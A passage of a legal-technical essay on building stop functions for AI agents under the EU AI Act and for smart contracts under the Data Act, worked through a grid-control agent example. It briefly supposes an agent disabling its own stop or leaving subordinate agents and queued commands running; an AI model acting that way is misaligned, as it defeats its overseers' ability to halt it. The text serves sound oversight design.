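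The model developer does not have to supply the stop button. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out that a model provider's compliance work does not cover an agent that another company builds. A voluntary code of practice details the additional safety rules for the most capable models. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code recognises loss of control as a risk but does not discuss model-level emergency stops.

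This allocation is reasonable for the stop itself, because the agent builder controls the software through which the agent acts and can block commands whatever the model produces. It works less well for the knowledge an overseer needs to decide when to stop. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that helping people interpret outputs and detect failures requires detailed information about the model, which the Act's disclosure rules do not ensure that the agent builder receives.

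In practice, the model developer may still be able to stop the agent. If the grid agent reaches its model over the internet, it will lose the model when the developer withdraws access, and the developer may not know that a transformer depends on the model. The amended Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with suppliers of models, tools and services, covering the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The agent builder should use that agreement to secure notice before the developer changes or withdraws the model.

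Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the requirement to have a written agreement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. An agent builder that downloads an open model may never have spoken to its developer, and it is unclear whether the licence would count as the written agreement.

The agent builder is normally the provider. If the network company built the agent and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer. A builder that included the data-purchase contract in the product it sold would also be a vendor under the Data Act, and would have to build both stops. If the agent wrote and deployed a new contract while running, there might be no vendor. In that case, the interruption duty would apply only to someone who counted as deploying the contract professionally for others.

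The deployer is closest to what the agent does but often knows the least about how it works. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software providers in the United States have sometimes shifted risk management to users, which undermines risk management when those users lack practical control. The grid agent's provider would do the same if its instructions told the engineer to check every command and stop the agent at the first wrong one. No engineer can check 60 commands a minute, so such an instruction should not discharge the provider's own duty.

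The AI Act gives the counterparty, here the supplier of meter readings, no power to stop the agent. The supplier's data feed might count as a service used in a high-risk system, which would bring the supplier under Article 25(4). But Article 25(4) requires an agreement with the agent's provider, and the supplier deals only with the network company. Under the Data Act, however, the supplier is one of the parties whose consent matters.

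The network company therefore has two stops that different people may control. If the engineer halts the agent after four hours, the contract will keep buying readings that nobody uses, costing up to €4,000 over the remaining 20 hours. If the supplier interrupts the contract, the agent may keep sending commands based on old readings. The company should give the engineer on shift authority over both stops, as far as the agreement with the supplier allows, and require the supplier to alert the control room whenever it interrupts deliveries.

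The table applies if the network company has not taken over the provider's role, and if the data-sharing agreement lets either party interrupt the smart contract but lets them terminate it only together.

| Role | Grid agent (AI Act) | Data-purchase contract (Data Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the stop | The agent's provider, which may specify measures for the network company to implement | The vendor of the data-purchase application |
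| May use it | The engineer on shift, without outside consent | Nobody named in the Act; under the agreement, either party may interrupt and both together may terminate |
| Must use it | The network company must suspend use on signs of risk; the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant system | Nobody under Article 36; the agreement or other law may oblige a party to stop |
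| Answers if it fails | The provider for a defective stop; the network company for an overseer without competence or authority | The vendor for a missing or defective function; a party that stops without grounds answers to the other under contract law |

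## Building the stop function

The AI Act describes the stop function with the words "intervene", "interrupt" and "halt", while the Data Act uses "terminate", "reset", "stop" and "interrupt". An engineer has to build different mechanisms to satisfy these terms, and the Data Act also specifies where some of those mechanisms must be located.

### The verbs in the AI Act

To intervene, the engineer on shift must be able to change what the grid agent does while it keeps running, for example by instructing it to leave a care home's heat pumps alone. The provider has to write the agent so that it reads such instructions before each decision and cannot overwrite them. If the agent read its settings only at start-up, the engineer would have to stop it to change anything.

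The engineer needs a control that can interrupt the agent even when the agent malfunctions. A button that adds the message "stop now" to the agent's instructions works only if the model reads the message and follows it, and a malfunctioning agent may do neither. The stop signal should instead go to the software that runs the model or to the equipment that relays the agent's commands.

If the agent sends 60 commands a minute and takes ten seconds to stop, it will send ten more commands after someone presses the button. The provider has to decide whether a halt means that the agent makes no new decisions, that it sends no new commands, or that no earlier command is still waiting to run. The control-room screen should show when the agent has halted in that sense, because otherwise the engineer knows only that someone pressed the button.

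The Act accepts "a similar procedure" instead of a stop button, but "similar" should exclude procedures that one person can't carry out quickly. If the engineer had to file a request with the IT department and wait 20 minutes, the agent would send another 1,200 commands, and it would be hard to call that procedure similar. AESIA expects the provider's manuals to describe how the deployer interrupts the system, whether by a built-in mechanism, a procedure or both.

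Article 14(4)(e), in the European Commission's consolidated text, does not mention restarting. A stop that erased the agent's record of which devices it had turned down might therefore comply, but the network company would struggle to restart the agent. AESIA wants a business continuity plan that restores the process the system supported. The provider can help by storing the agent's records outside the agent.

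### The verbs in the Data Act

In the Data Act's text on EUR-Lex, "terminate" applies only to continued transactions, so it covers the hourly payments still to come. The Act does not require the vendor to reverse payments the contract has already made.

The Act applies both "stop" and "interrupt" to "the operation" and does not explain how the two verbs differ. If "stop" adds anything, it probably means ending the operation with no plan to resume it. A vendor can cover both verbs with one status setting that has one value for a suspended contract and another for a finished one.

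"Reset" needs more care because, in ordinary engineering, a reset returns a program to its starting condition. If that erased the list of batches the contract had already paid for, the contract could pay for the same readings twice, which is the kind of accidental execution the provision is meant to prevent. A reset should therefore restore the contract's settings but keep its payment record.

The Data Act joins these verbs with "or", so on a literal reading one internal function is enough, and a vendor may leave out the reset. Leaving out more would be risky, because the heading of point (b) is "safe termination and interruption" and recital 104 describes a requirement that contracts can be both interrupted and terminated. The vendor should therefore provide both a temporary stop and a permanent one. The Data Act has no equivalent of "intervene", so it does not require any way to change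 a contract's terms while it runs.

### Inside the contract or outside the system

The Data Act requires internal functions for interruption but not for termination, so a switch outside the contract can be used only for termination. The Bundesnetzagentur's summary mentions only "mechanisms" for termination and interruption, so a vendor who relied on it could wrongly conclude that an external switch was enough for both.

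The AI Act has no such requirement. The network company could stop the grid agent at the gateway that relays commands to the batteries, even if the provider had never worked on that gateway, as long as the provider had identified this measure before the sale. But a vendor could not meet the Data Act's interruption provision by telling the company to empty the account from which the contract pays, even though that would also stop the payments.

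Many independent computers run a smart contract on a public ledger, so no single operator can switch it off. Nobody can change the code at a contract's address after deployment, according to *Smart contract security*, a developer guide on ethereum.org. A vendor who leaves out the stop function will usually be unable to add it later.

The requirement is harder to justify for a smart contract on the vendor's own server, where an operator can shut the program down. But an internal function can block payments while leaving refunds open, whereas cutting off the server blocks both.

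At least one of an agent's stops is better placed outside its software, because a stop inside can fail along with the software, and an agent with permission to edit its own settings might disable the stop. An external stop avoids both problems, but it may cut the agent off halfway through a group of related commands. The grid agent's provider would do well to build an orderly stop into the agent and specify an external one in case that fails.

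### A contract that can be paused

Suppose the network company deposits €4,800 in the data-purchase contract, and the contract releases €200 for each hourly batch. A version that either party can pause might look like this:

```
status = ACTIVE
paid = empty list

pay(batch):
    require status is ACTIVE
    require batch is complete and not in paid
    add batch to paid
    send €200 to supplier

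pause():
    require caller is an authorised pauser
    require status is ACTIVE
    status = PAUSED

resume():
    require status is PAUSED
    require both parties have signed, or 2 hours have passed
    status = ACTIVE

terminate():
    require status is not ENDED
    require both parties have signed
    status = ENDED
    return unspent deposit to network company
```

The stop function consists of a status flag, a check of that flag before each payment, and a rule about who may change it. When a pauser sets the flag to PAUSED, the next call to `pay` fails at its first line and no money moves. The pause does not reverse earlier payments. The parties can still terminate the contract and recover the deposit during a pause, because `terminate` does not require an active contract.

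The pause flag affects only functions that check it, so the developer must add the check to each function that should be pausable. OpenZeppelin, which publishes a library of ready-made contract code, warns that including its pause module does not do this automatically. The pattern must also be adapted to the platform. For example, OpenZeppelin's *Pausable* for contracts in the Daml language has to work without a global lookup that shows whether a resource is paused.

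A thief exploited a gap of this kind in November 2025. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes how the operators of the Sonic blockchain froze suspected attackers' addresses within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker signed approvals that let an unfrozen address move the money, and 78.5% of the funds were lost. If the data-purchase contract had a second function for paying the supplier a late fee, that function would need the check too.

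Applications made of several contracts need more than one flag. *Axient* (2026), a design for leveraged markets on event outcomes, has modules that pause separately, so a flag in one module would leave risky operations available in another. A guardian can pause the risk-increasing operations in all the modules at once. The design also specifies whether a pause cancels a pending order or lets it persist. A vendor whose application orders readings through one contract and pays through another must likewise decide whether a pause cancels batches already on order.

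A smart contract that can be paused should extend its deadlines by the length of any pause. *On and Off-Blockchain Enforcement Of Smart Contracts* (2018) describes an agreement to buy data from a person's home sensors, in which the buyer must pay within 24 hours of learning that the seller has accepted. Missing the deadline ends the agreement abnormally and leaves the parties to sort it out offline. If a pause blocked payment while the 24 hours kept running, the buyer could miss the deadline because of the pause.

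### Keys, upgrades and termination

The authorised pauser can be one key-holder or a group. With a multi-signature account, a set number of key-holders, such as three out of five, must sign before the pause takes effect. This makes it harder for a thief or a rogue employee to misuse the stop, but stopping takes longer.

Elem and Talmon measured how long 52 emergency interventions on blockchain systems took. Fixed groups of key-holders contained the incident in a median of about 30 minutes, delegated committees took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes by a whole community took days to weeks. The committee and voting figures rest on only nine and five cases respectively, and several of the votes were about recovering money after someone else had contained the attack. Even so, a vote would be too slow for a data purchase that lasts 24 hours, whereas a 30-minute response would let through at most one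 mistaken payment.

A time limit on each pause helps prevent one party from freezing the contract indefinitely. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) examines a working example, the CircuitBreaker of the cryptocurrency service Lido, which lets a registered pauser suspend a protected contract for a limited time. The code above limits each pause to two hours, but it needs another rule to stop a party from pausing again immediately afterwards.

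The power to pause should last as long as the contract runs. When an attacker exploited the trading system Balancer in November 2025, its team could pause the newer pools but not some older ones, because the period for pausing them had ended. The designers had limited that period so that the pools would eventually become unchangeable. A vendor who did the same with a data-sharing contract would have trouble arguing, once that period ended, that the contract still included a function to interrupt its operation.

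An upgrade mechanism lets the vendor repair the fault that caused the pause. In the common proxy pattern, one contract holds the data and money and forwards every call to a second contract, which contains the logic. To upgrade, the vendor deploys new logic and changes the forwarding address. *Smart contract security* warns that upgrades often need several parties' approval and can be too slow in an emergency, so they do not replace a pause. Upgrades also create a risk, because anyone who can replace the logic can remove the pause or change the price.

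Termination adds a status, ENDED, that no function can reverse. In the code above, `pay` and `resume` both fail once it is set. The code and the payment record stay in place, which makes it easier to meet the Data Act's separate requirement that the parties be able to archive them.

### The 2024 feasibility study

Before the Data Act applied, *The Feasibility of a Smart Contract "Kill Switch"* (Seneviratne, 2024) examined whether existing blockchains could support the Act's interruption duty. It compares the stopping methods, strengths, weaknesses and governance of nine platforms, including Ethereum, Solana and Hyperledger Fabric. It is a desk comparison with no prototype or measurements.

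Seneviratne found a way to comply with the Data Act's interruption duty on all nine blockchain platforms. On Ethereum, which has no external kill switch, developers can write a pause, an upgrade mechanism or a self-destruct function into the contract. On Hyperledger Fabric, where known organisations run the network, administrators can stop or remove a contract. The study recommends separate keys for pausing and resuming, and new keys after each use, so that a thief who gets one key cannot both pause and resume the contract.

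The finding overstates how well Hyperledger Fabric meets the law as adopted. Seneviratne cites the duty as Article 30, its number in the Commission's proposal, and accepts administrative control as support for it. Under the final Article 36, an administrator who removes a contract from outside provides a termination mechanism but not an internal function. The vendor would still have to write a pause into the contract's code, and Hyperledger Fabric does not prevent this.

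Ethereum has since changed its self-destruct function, which used to delete a contract's code and storage. The function now deletes them only if it runs in the same transaction that created the contract. Otherwise, it just sends away the contract's money. Dedaub's *Removal of SELFDESTRUCT* (2023) explains the change, which was then only a proposal. *EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026) treats this limit as part of Ethereum's current rules and would keep it. A data-purchase contract that self-destructed today could start paying again if someone refilled it, so the vendor needs a permanent status flag.

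Many people in the blockchain industry objected to the duty because public ledgers are meant to be immutable, a conflict that also matters to the debate about repeal. CoinDesk's *EU Smart Contract Regulations Included in Council’s Data Act Draft* (2023) reported fears that most smart contracts would be unable to comply, and Osborne Clarke notes that the blockchain community challenged the proposals. New contracts can meet the technical objection because a pause written in at deployment does not alter the ledger. The code stays the same, past transactions remain, and the pause is recorded as one more transaction. This does not help contracts already deployed without a pause or an upgrade mechanism, or satisfy people who chose a public ledger so that nobody could stop the program.

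### Where a stop can act on an agent

An agent works in a loop. Supervising software gives the model its goal and the latest information, the model chooses an action, and the software carries it out by calling a tool, such as the interface that sends commands to a battery. The result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats. An agent may also schedule jobs for later or start subordinate agents for part of the work. A stop can act at any of these points, but a stop at any one of them leaves something running.

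| Where the stop acts | What happens | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| The model's loop | The supervising software stops asking the model for decisions | Commands already sent or queued; subordinate agents |
| Tool calls | A gateway rejects the agent's new commands | The model, which may try other tools; jobs already past the gateway |
| Credentials and spending authority | The deployer withdraws the agent's keys and permission to pay | The model; sessions already open; payments already authorised |
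| Queued jobs | The scheduler deletes commands that are waiting | The agent, which can fill the queue again |
| Subordinate agents | The supervising software shuts down the agents that the main agent started | The main agent, which can start new ones |

Suppose the grid agent schedules its commands five minutes ahead and leaves control of the heat pumps to a subordinate agent. If the engineer stops only the main loop at 6 pm, the queue will send its remaining 300 commands by 6.05 pm, and the subordinate agent will keep running without direction. If the engineer clears the queue but leaves the loop running, the agent will add a new command every second.

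The stop procedure should therefore first close the gateway to the main agent and its subordinate, then clear the queue, then shut down both loops, and finally withdraw the credentials as a safeguard against any process it missed. The supervising software needs a list of every subordinate agent, because it cannot shut down one it has no record of. These steps cannot recall a command that has already reached a battery, and whether to clear the queue at all depends on what state the network company needs the devices to be in.

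Shutting down the agent's loop as well as closing the gateway takes little extra work and avoids a dispute over whether the system has stopped. The AI Act requires "the system" to come to a halt, and a model that keeps making decisions may not have halted, even if the gateway blocks its commands. It could also start acting again as soon as someone reopened the gateway. A provider might still argue that closing the gateway is enough under the Act, because an agent whose commands are blocked poses little risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

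### Stopping the grid agent and its data purchases

The data payments continue even after the agent has stopped completely, because nothing in the `pay` function depends on whether the agent is running. Withdrawing the agent's spending authority does not stop the payments either, since the money is already in the contract.

The company's procedure for stopping the agent can include calling `pause` on the contract and then, if the agent will be off for long, terminating the contract with the supplier's agreement. The control room needs its own key to pause the contract. If only the agent's key can do so, the company will lose its means of stopping the payments when it withdraws the agent's credentials.

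Pausing the contract leaves the agent's loop running on the last batch of readings it received, unless the provider has programmed it otherwise. During a two-hour pause, the agent would send 7,200 commands based on readings that could be three hours old by the end.

A smart contract can record an event whenever someone pauses it, and monitoring software can turn that event into an alarm, so the control room does not have to rely on the supplier to report a pause. The alarm should not halt the agent automatically, since the transformer may still need the load reduction. The engineer could instead raise the agent's safety margin while the readings are out of date.

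## Defining the safe state

Stopping a program can cause harm if something else depends on it. The AI Act addresses this problem with the phrase "halt in a safe state", and the Data Act requires "safe termination and interruption". Neither regulation defines what "safe" means when a system stops, so whoever designs the stop has to work it out.

### How the phrase entered the AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal required that the overseer be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, but did not mention the system's condition afterwards. The member states' governments kept the stop requirement in their own version in late 2022 and also left out the system's condition after a stop.

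The European Parliament added the safe state in its amendments of 14 June 2023, published on EUR-Lex. They required a procedure that lets the system halt in a safe state, except if human interference increased the risks or would "negatively impact the performance" in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The final Act kept the safe state but dropped the exception.

Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, welcome the safe state but criticise the deletion of the exception. They give the example of a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation, where simply switching it off could be fatal. They also question whether people are better than AI at medical decisions that need great precision or leave little time. They argue that human intervention would be neither possible nor desirable in some applications,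 and they cannot see why the exception was removed for those.

The deletion is easier to defend than they suggest, at least for the part about performance. Almost any stop makes a system perform worse while it lasts. The grid agent coordinates 4,000 devices better than an engineer could, so its provider might have argued that it needed no stop. But the provider has to decide before the sale, when nobody knows how the agent will behave on a particular evening. If it left out the stop because people usually perform worse than the agent, the engineer would be unable to stop the agent on an evening when it performed worse than a person would.

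The part of the exception about increased risk is easier to defend, because halting some systems is dangerous. But a provider can often reduce that danger. For example, the vital-signs system could hand over to a conventional monitor with fixed alarms before it shuts down. The final text requires this work, which the exception would have let the provider skip.

A provider that cannot find a safe way to halt its system might rely on the words "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4). But Parliament's version contained similar words as well as an exception for risky stops, so Parliament presumably thought that proportionality alone did not cover these cases. A market surveillance authority could reply that the legislature considered the exception and rejected it. That reply is not conclusive, because the Act gives no reason for the deletion and the negotiators may have found the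 exception redundant.

### Safe for whom

If "safe state" is read literally, as the state of the system itself, the words add nothing to the 2021 proposal, because every halted program would be in a safe state. The grid agent would be safe once it stopped running, even if the transformer was overheating.

Article 14(2) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, supports a wider reading of "safe state". Human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a halt that creates such a risk works against that aim. A safe state is therefore better understood as one in which the stopped system causes no unacceptable harm, whether from functions that are still running or from theloss of those that have stopped.

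Article 14(2) does not mention property, although the Act's definition of a safety component does. A provider could therefore argue that a halt is safe if it destroys a transformer but injures nobody. That argument would be weak in the grid agent's case, because a failed transformer on a cold evening can cut off people's heating and any medical equipment they use at home.

### Emergency stops and stop categories

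Machinery law has dealt with the same problem for much longer. The EU's Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, requires an emergency stop to halt a dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, it must also trigger protective movements, or allow someone to trigger them, such as moving a pair of rollers apart to free a trapped hand. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine. A new regulation replaces the directive from 20 January 2027.

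The Directive also exempts machines from the emergency stop requirement if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. This exception is narrower than the one Parliament proposed for AI, because it does not cover a machine that would merely perform worse with an emergency stop. A machine without an emergency stop must still have an ordinary control that brings it safely to a complete stop.

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories:

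- **Category 0** cuts power to the moving parts at once. This suits a small conveyor belt that comes to rest almost immediately.
- **Category 1** stops the machine under control and then cuts the power. A heavy rotating drum may need its motor to slow it down, and would keep spinning for longer if the power went first.
- **Category 2** stops the machine under control and leaves the power on. A robot arm can then hold a heavy part in place instead of letting it sag.

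The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. A category 2 stop is for normal operation because it leaves the machine powered, so the machine could move again.

For an agent, the nearest equivalent of power is its ability to send commands. A category 0 stop of the grid agent would kill its process and close the gateway at the same time. In a category 1 stop, the supervising software would first put the batteries and heat pumps into a suitable condition and then cut the agent off. In a category 2 stop, the agent would stop acting but keep its access to the devices.

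The comparison is limited because most machines are safe once they are at rest, so the categories mainly concern how to bring them to rest. The grid agent's devices have to keep drawing less power after the agent has stopped. The agent should lose its access, as in category 1, while a much simpler program keeps enough access to control the devices. An engineer who thinks of the stop only as cutting the power will overlook the need for that program.

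### Standards for AI systems

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines a safe state as one "that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". Under the specification, every other state is unsafe, including any uncertain state.

The words "lead to" matter for the grid agent. One minute after an abrupt halt, the load may be barely above the limit and nothing may have broken, but the state is already unsafe because of what it leads to. Under the rule on uncertain states, if the control room cannot tell whether the heat pumps are following their instructions, it has to treat the state as unsafe, even if every heat pump is following them.

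The definition would be too strict as a legal test. A household whose heat pump runs at reduced power all evening has suffered an unwanted consequence, so read literally, the definition might leave the agent with no safe state. The AI Act's risk management rules allow some remaining risk if it is judged acceptable, and it would be odd to hold the stop to a higher standard than the rest of the system.

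ISO/IEC also define an out-of-control state, in which a system cannot listen for control instructions or carry them out. Communication failures and security problems can cause this state, and an engineer could also cause it by accident. If the only route to the batteries runs through the gateway, and the stop closes the gateway to everyone, the agent will halt but nobody will be able to control the batteries.

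The specification's advice on designing states is the most useful part for a provider. Each state should mean something for the system's purpose, last long enough for people to test it, be visible to qualified staff, and be reached through a defined set of operations. "All devices are on the evening schedule, and the control room has confirmation from at least 95% of them" meets these criteria, while "the agent is off" fails most of them. The right percentage depends on the transformer's spare capacity.

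Stopping the agent also transfers control to someone else. ISO/IEC treat that transfer as a process in which one controller releases the points at which it can act on the system and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. A stop procedure that covers only the release leaves the devices without a controller.

A European standard on human oversight is still in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, published draft prEN 18229-3 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August. The comment period ended on 7 October.

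The draft groups "safe state transition" with disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as functions that the overseer needs. These four headings follow points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), but the draft has no separate heading for a stop button. It evidently treats the stop as a move from one state to another, as ISO/IEC do. Under risk management, the draft also covers how much time there is to react and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

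That last topic comes close to the exception that Parliament wanted. A clause specifying what providers must build for cases where people are too slow, such as an automatic move to a safe state, would fit the Act well. But letting providers leave out the human stop would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, and a standard cannot create an exemption that the legislature removed.

### The grid agent's safe state

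Suppose each of the grid agent's commands holds down one device's load for 67 minutes, about the time the agent needs to work through all 4,000 devices at 60 a minute. The engineer halts the agent at 6 pm, when the total load is exactly 10 MW, and nothing replaces it.

Every minute after that, the commands to 60 devices expire, which adds 22.5 kilowatts to the load at an average of 375 watts per device. The load reaches 10.45 MW at 6.20 pm and 11.5 MW at about 7.07 pm, which is 15% above the transformer's limit. If the devices returned to normal as soon as they lost contact with the agent, the load would jump to 11.5 MW immediately. A transformer can usually carry a small overload for a while because it takes time to heat up, but the engineer cannot rely on that for a whole evening.

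The safe state for this agent is therefore a fallback schedule that keeps the load at or below 10 MW without the agent, rather than inactivity. The simplest schedule would repeat the agent's last commands as they expire, which needs no model or new meter readings, but the engineer may have halted the agent because those commands were wrong. If the agent had switched off the heating in a care home, for example, repeating its commands would keep the heating off.

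A schedule prepared in advance avoids this. For example, the network company could exempt 200 devices in care homes and the homes of vulnerable people, and have each of the other 3,800 draw about 395 watts less. Each device would store the schedule and switch to it when it received a single signal or lost contact for too long. The program that sends the signal needs its own route through the gateway, because the stop closes the gateway to the agent. The agent should not be able to edit the schedule, because a faulty agent could spoil it before anyone needed it.

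The schedule is cruder than the agent. On a mild evening it would cut more power than necessary. If the unmanaged load reached 12 MW, it would leave the transformer carrying 10.5 MW, and the engineer would have to cut another 0.5 MW by other means. Homes get colder the longer the schedule runs, so it needs a time limit.

If all the devices came back on at 10 pm, 1.5 MW of load would return at once, and the heat pumps might draw more than usual to reheat the houses. Releasing 67 devices a minute would spread the return over an hour. The provider and the network company therefore have to plan how this safe state begins, how long it lasts and how it ends.

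The Act doesn't say how the provider and its customer should divide the work of defining the safe state. The provider has to specify oversight measures before the sale, but it may not know the limit of each customer's transformer or which homes to exempt. The Act's article on robustness mentions backup and fail-safe plans as an option. Parliament's amendments would have had the provider make these plans with the user's input where necessary, but the final text doesn't mention that input. For the grid agent, the provider could supply the mechanism and a cautious default, and require the network company to enter its own figures before the agent will start.

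### "Safe termination" in the Data Act

The interruption provision uses "safe" only in its heading. The text below it, which DATUREX's *Art. 36 Data Act* reproduces, is about ending the "continued execution of transactions" and avoiding "future accidental executions". Both phrases concern what happens after the interruption, so on this reading, a termination is safe if the contract stops and does not accidentally start executing transactions again.

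Point (b) does not say what should happen to a half-finished exchange, so a vendor that wrote only a reliable stop would have a good argument that it had complied. The word "safe" could still be read to require more. The text introduces accidental executions with "in particular", which makes them the main concern but not the only one, and a stop that leaves one party with neither its money nor its data is hardly safe in the ordinary sense.

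If someone pauses the grid agent's data-purchase contract after hour 10 of 24, the contract has paid out €2,000 of the €4,800 deposit and still holds €2,800. If the network company has received ten good batches, neither side owes the other anything, and the pause is safe under any interpretation.

Now suppose the supplier insists on payment at the start of each hour, and the pause comes during hour 11. The contract has paid out €2,200, but the company has received only ten batches of readings. The supplier could deliver the eleventh batch later, but by then it would be of little use for predicting the load. The supplier could refund the €200, although a pause that blocks every payment might block the refund too. The Data Act does not specify which of these should happen.

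Payment on delivery puts the supplier at risk instead. If the eleventh batch arrives just before the pause, the company has the readings but the supplier is still owed €200. If the parties then terminate the contract, a function that returns the whole unspent deposit would send the company €2,800, including the supplier's €200. The vendor should have the function pay for delivered batches first, so that the supplier receives €200 and the company gets back €2,600.

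The standard remedy for half-finished exchanges in computer science is the atomic operation, which ISO/IEC define as one that is "guaranteed to be either performed or not performed". If payment and delivery formed one atomic operation, no pause could fall between them. A smart contract can achieve this when both sides of the exchange are on the same ledger. Meter readings usually travel over an ordinary network, so the contract cannot reliably detect whether they have arrived. But it can hold the €200 in a separate balance until the company's system confirms receipt, and let the supplier prove delivery if the company wrongly denies it.

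The only duty Article 36 adds for the period after a stop is archiving, in point (c). The archive would help the parties prove that the company had paid for hour 11, but it would prove that no batch had arrived only if the contract also recorded deliveries. It would not get the €200 back. It is unclear whether the duty covers a short pause, so a vendor would be wise to keep the records then too.

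Point (e), which requires consistency with the data-sharing agreement, may protect the parties better than point (b). If the agreement makes €200 payable only for a complete batch, a smart contract that leaves the supplier with the money for hour 11 does not execute the agreement correctly. The parties can therefore obtain a safe end state that point (b) does not provide, but only if their agreement specifies one.

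### A procedure for specifying a safe state

The same four steps work for an agent and for a smart contract:

1. **List the ongoing effects.** Write down everything outside the system that will change once it stops, including harm that it is currently preventing.
2. **List the obligations in flight.** These are actions that the system has started but not finished, such as queued commands, payments without deliveries and deliveries without payments.
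3. **Choose a default for each item.** The system, or whatever replaces it, can complete the item, cancel it, hold it or hand it to a person.
4. **Set a time limit for each default.** Decide how long it can last before it does harm itself, and what happens then.

The default in step 3 needs particular care when it affects people who have no say in the stop. If a bank halts a credit-scoring agent, it could have the software refuse every unfinished application. That would be simple and protect the bank's money, but it would turn down applicants whom nobody had assessed. Handing the applications to a loan officer is safer, provided the officer can decide on them before the applicants lose the house or car they want to buy.

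The table below shows how the result could look for the grid agent and its data purchases, using the five-minute command queue and the two-hour limit on pauses from the earlier examples.

| Effect or obligation | Default when the system stops | Time limit and next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 MW of load reduction | Devices switch to the fallback schedule | Until 10 pm, then release over an hour unless the engineer extends it |
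| Up to 300 queued commands | Cancel them, because the schedule replaces them | Before the schedule starts |
| A batch delivered but not paid for | Hold the €200 in the contract | Two hours, then pay the supplier unless the company has reported a fault |
| A batch paid for but not delivered | Hold the €200 in a separate balance | Two hours, then refund the company |
| Batches not yet due | Suspend deliveries and payments | Two hours, then resume, or terminate by agreement |

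A provider should test such a list against different reasons for stopping, because a default that suits one may be wrong for another. The fallback schedule works if the agent is faulty or its readings are corrupted. But if the engineer halts the agent because the manufacturer has warned that running the heat pumps at low power damages them, the schedule will continue the damage. The engineer then needs another safe state, perhaps with the batteries providing more of the reduction and the network company disconnecting some other load. A single button can still trigger the stop, as long as the control room can choose a different schedule afterwards.

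The time limits also have to fit together. If the engineer halts both systems at 6 pm, the pause in the contract ends at 8 pm but the fallback schedule runs until 10 pm. The contract could then resume and spend €400 on two hours of readings that the halted agent will not use. The parties could agree in advance that a pause may last as long as the agent is off and that the supplier gets some compensation, since it would otherwise bear the cost of a fault in someone else's software.

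## When the system's behaviour is not fixed in advance

Even a well-designed stop function has no effect until someone sees a reason to use it. The parties to a smart contract can write down most of those reasons in advance, but the overseer of an AI agent often has to recognise a problem that nobody predicted.

### Scripted and adaptive systems

The interruption provision is meant to prevent accidental executions, and an execution is accidental only if it differs from what somebody intended. The code cannot be the standard for judging this, because a program follows its code, mistakes included. If a programmer forgets the check for duplicate batches, the data-purchase contract will pay twice for the same readings while running exactly as written. The standard has to be the data-sharing agreement, which the smart contract must match under Article 36(1)(e).

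The agreement in the grid agent example is short enough to turn into a list of stop conditions. The contract should stop if it is about to pay anything other than €200, pay for a batch twice, pay for an incomplete batch, or make a twenty-fifth payment. The list would not catch a complete batch of false readings, but the parties can write it before the contract runs, and a simple program can check each condition.

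The AI Act covers a different kind of system. Its definition of an AI system, which Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight* reproduces, refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and to systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system whose model never changes after the sale can still qualify. Such a system can still surprise its overseer, because nobody has written down its response to every combination of weather, prices and load.

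Article 14 therefore scales oversight to the system's autonomy and relies on people to spot anomalies and unexpected performance. Unexpected performance is not always a fault. If the grid agent starts turning down batteries at 3 pm, two hours before the usual peak, it may have found a better way to keep the load below 10 MW or it may have misread the forecast, and the engineer cannot tell which from the agreement.

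The network company can still list some outcomes that should always lead to a stop, such as a load above 10 MW or a command to a care home that the company has exempted. Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* covers, also calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. These measures only catch failures that someone anticipated, so the engineer has to catch any others.

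### How well people notice faults

Critics of human oversight can object that a stop button is of little use if its operator does not know when to press it. Recent experiments provide considerable support for this objection.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that an automatic check caught, and in the last two it contained an error that the check missed. Participants were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent.

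Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required check, but much of this extra work could not have exposed the error. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance would not be zero as it should.

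A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The overall success rate of 39% is not a general measure of human vigilance, because it ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks and some participants said the stakes felt low.

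The type of error mattered in a much larger experiment too. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. By analogy, the engineer would probably notice a command to cut a heat pump's power by 900%, but might well miss a plausible command that breaks the company's policy on vulnerable households.

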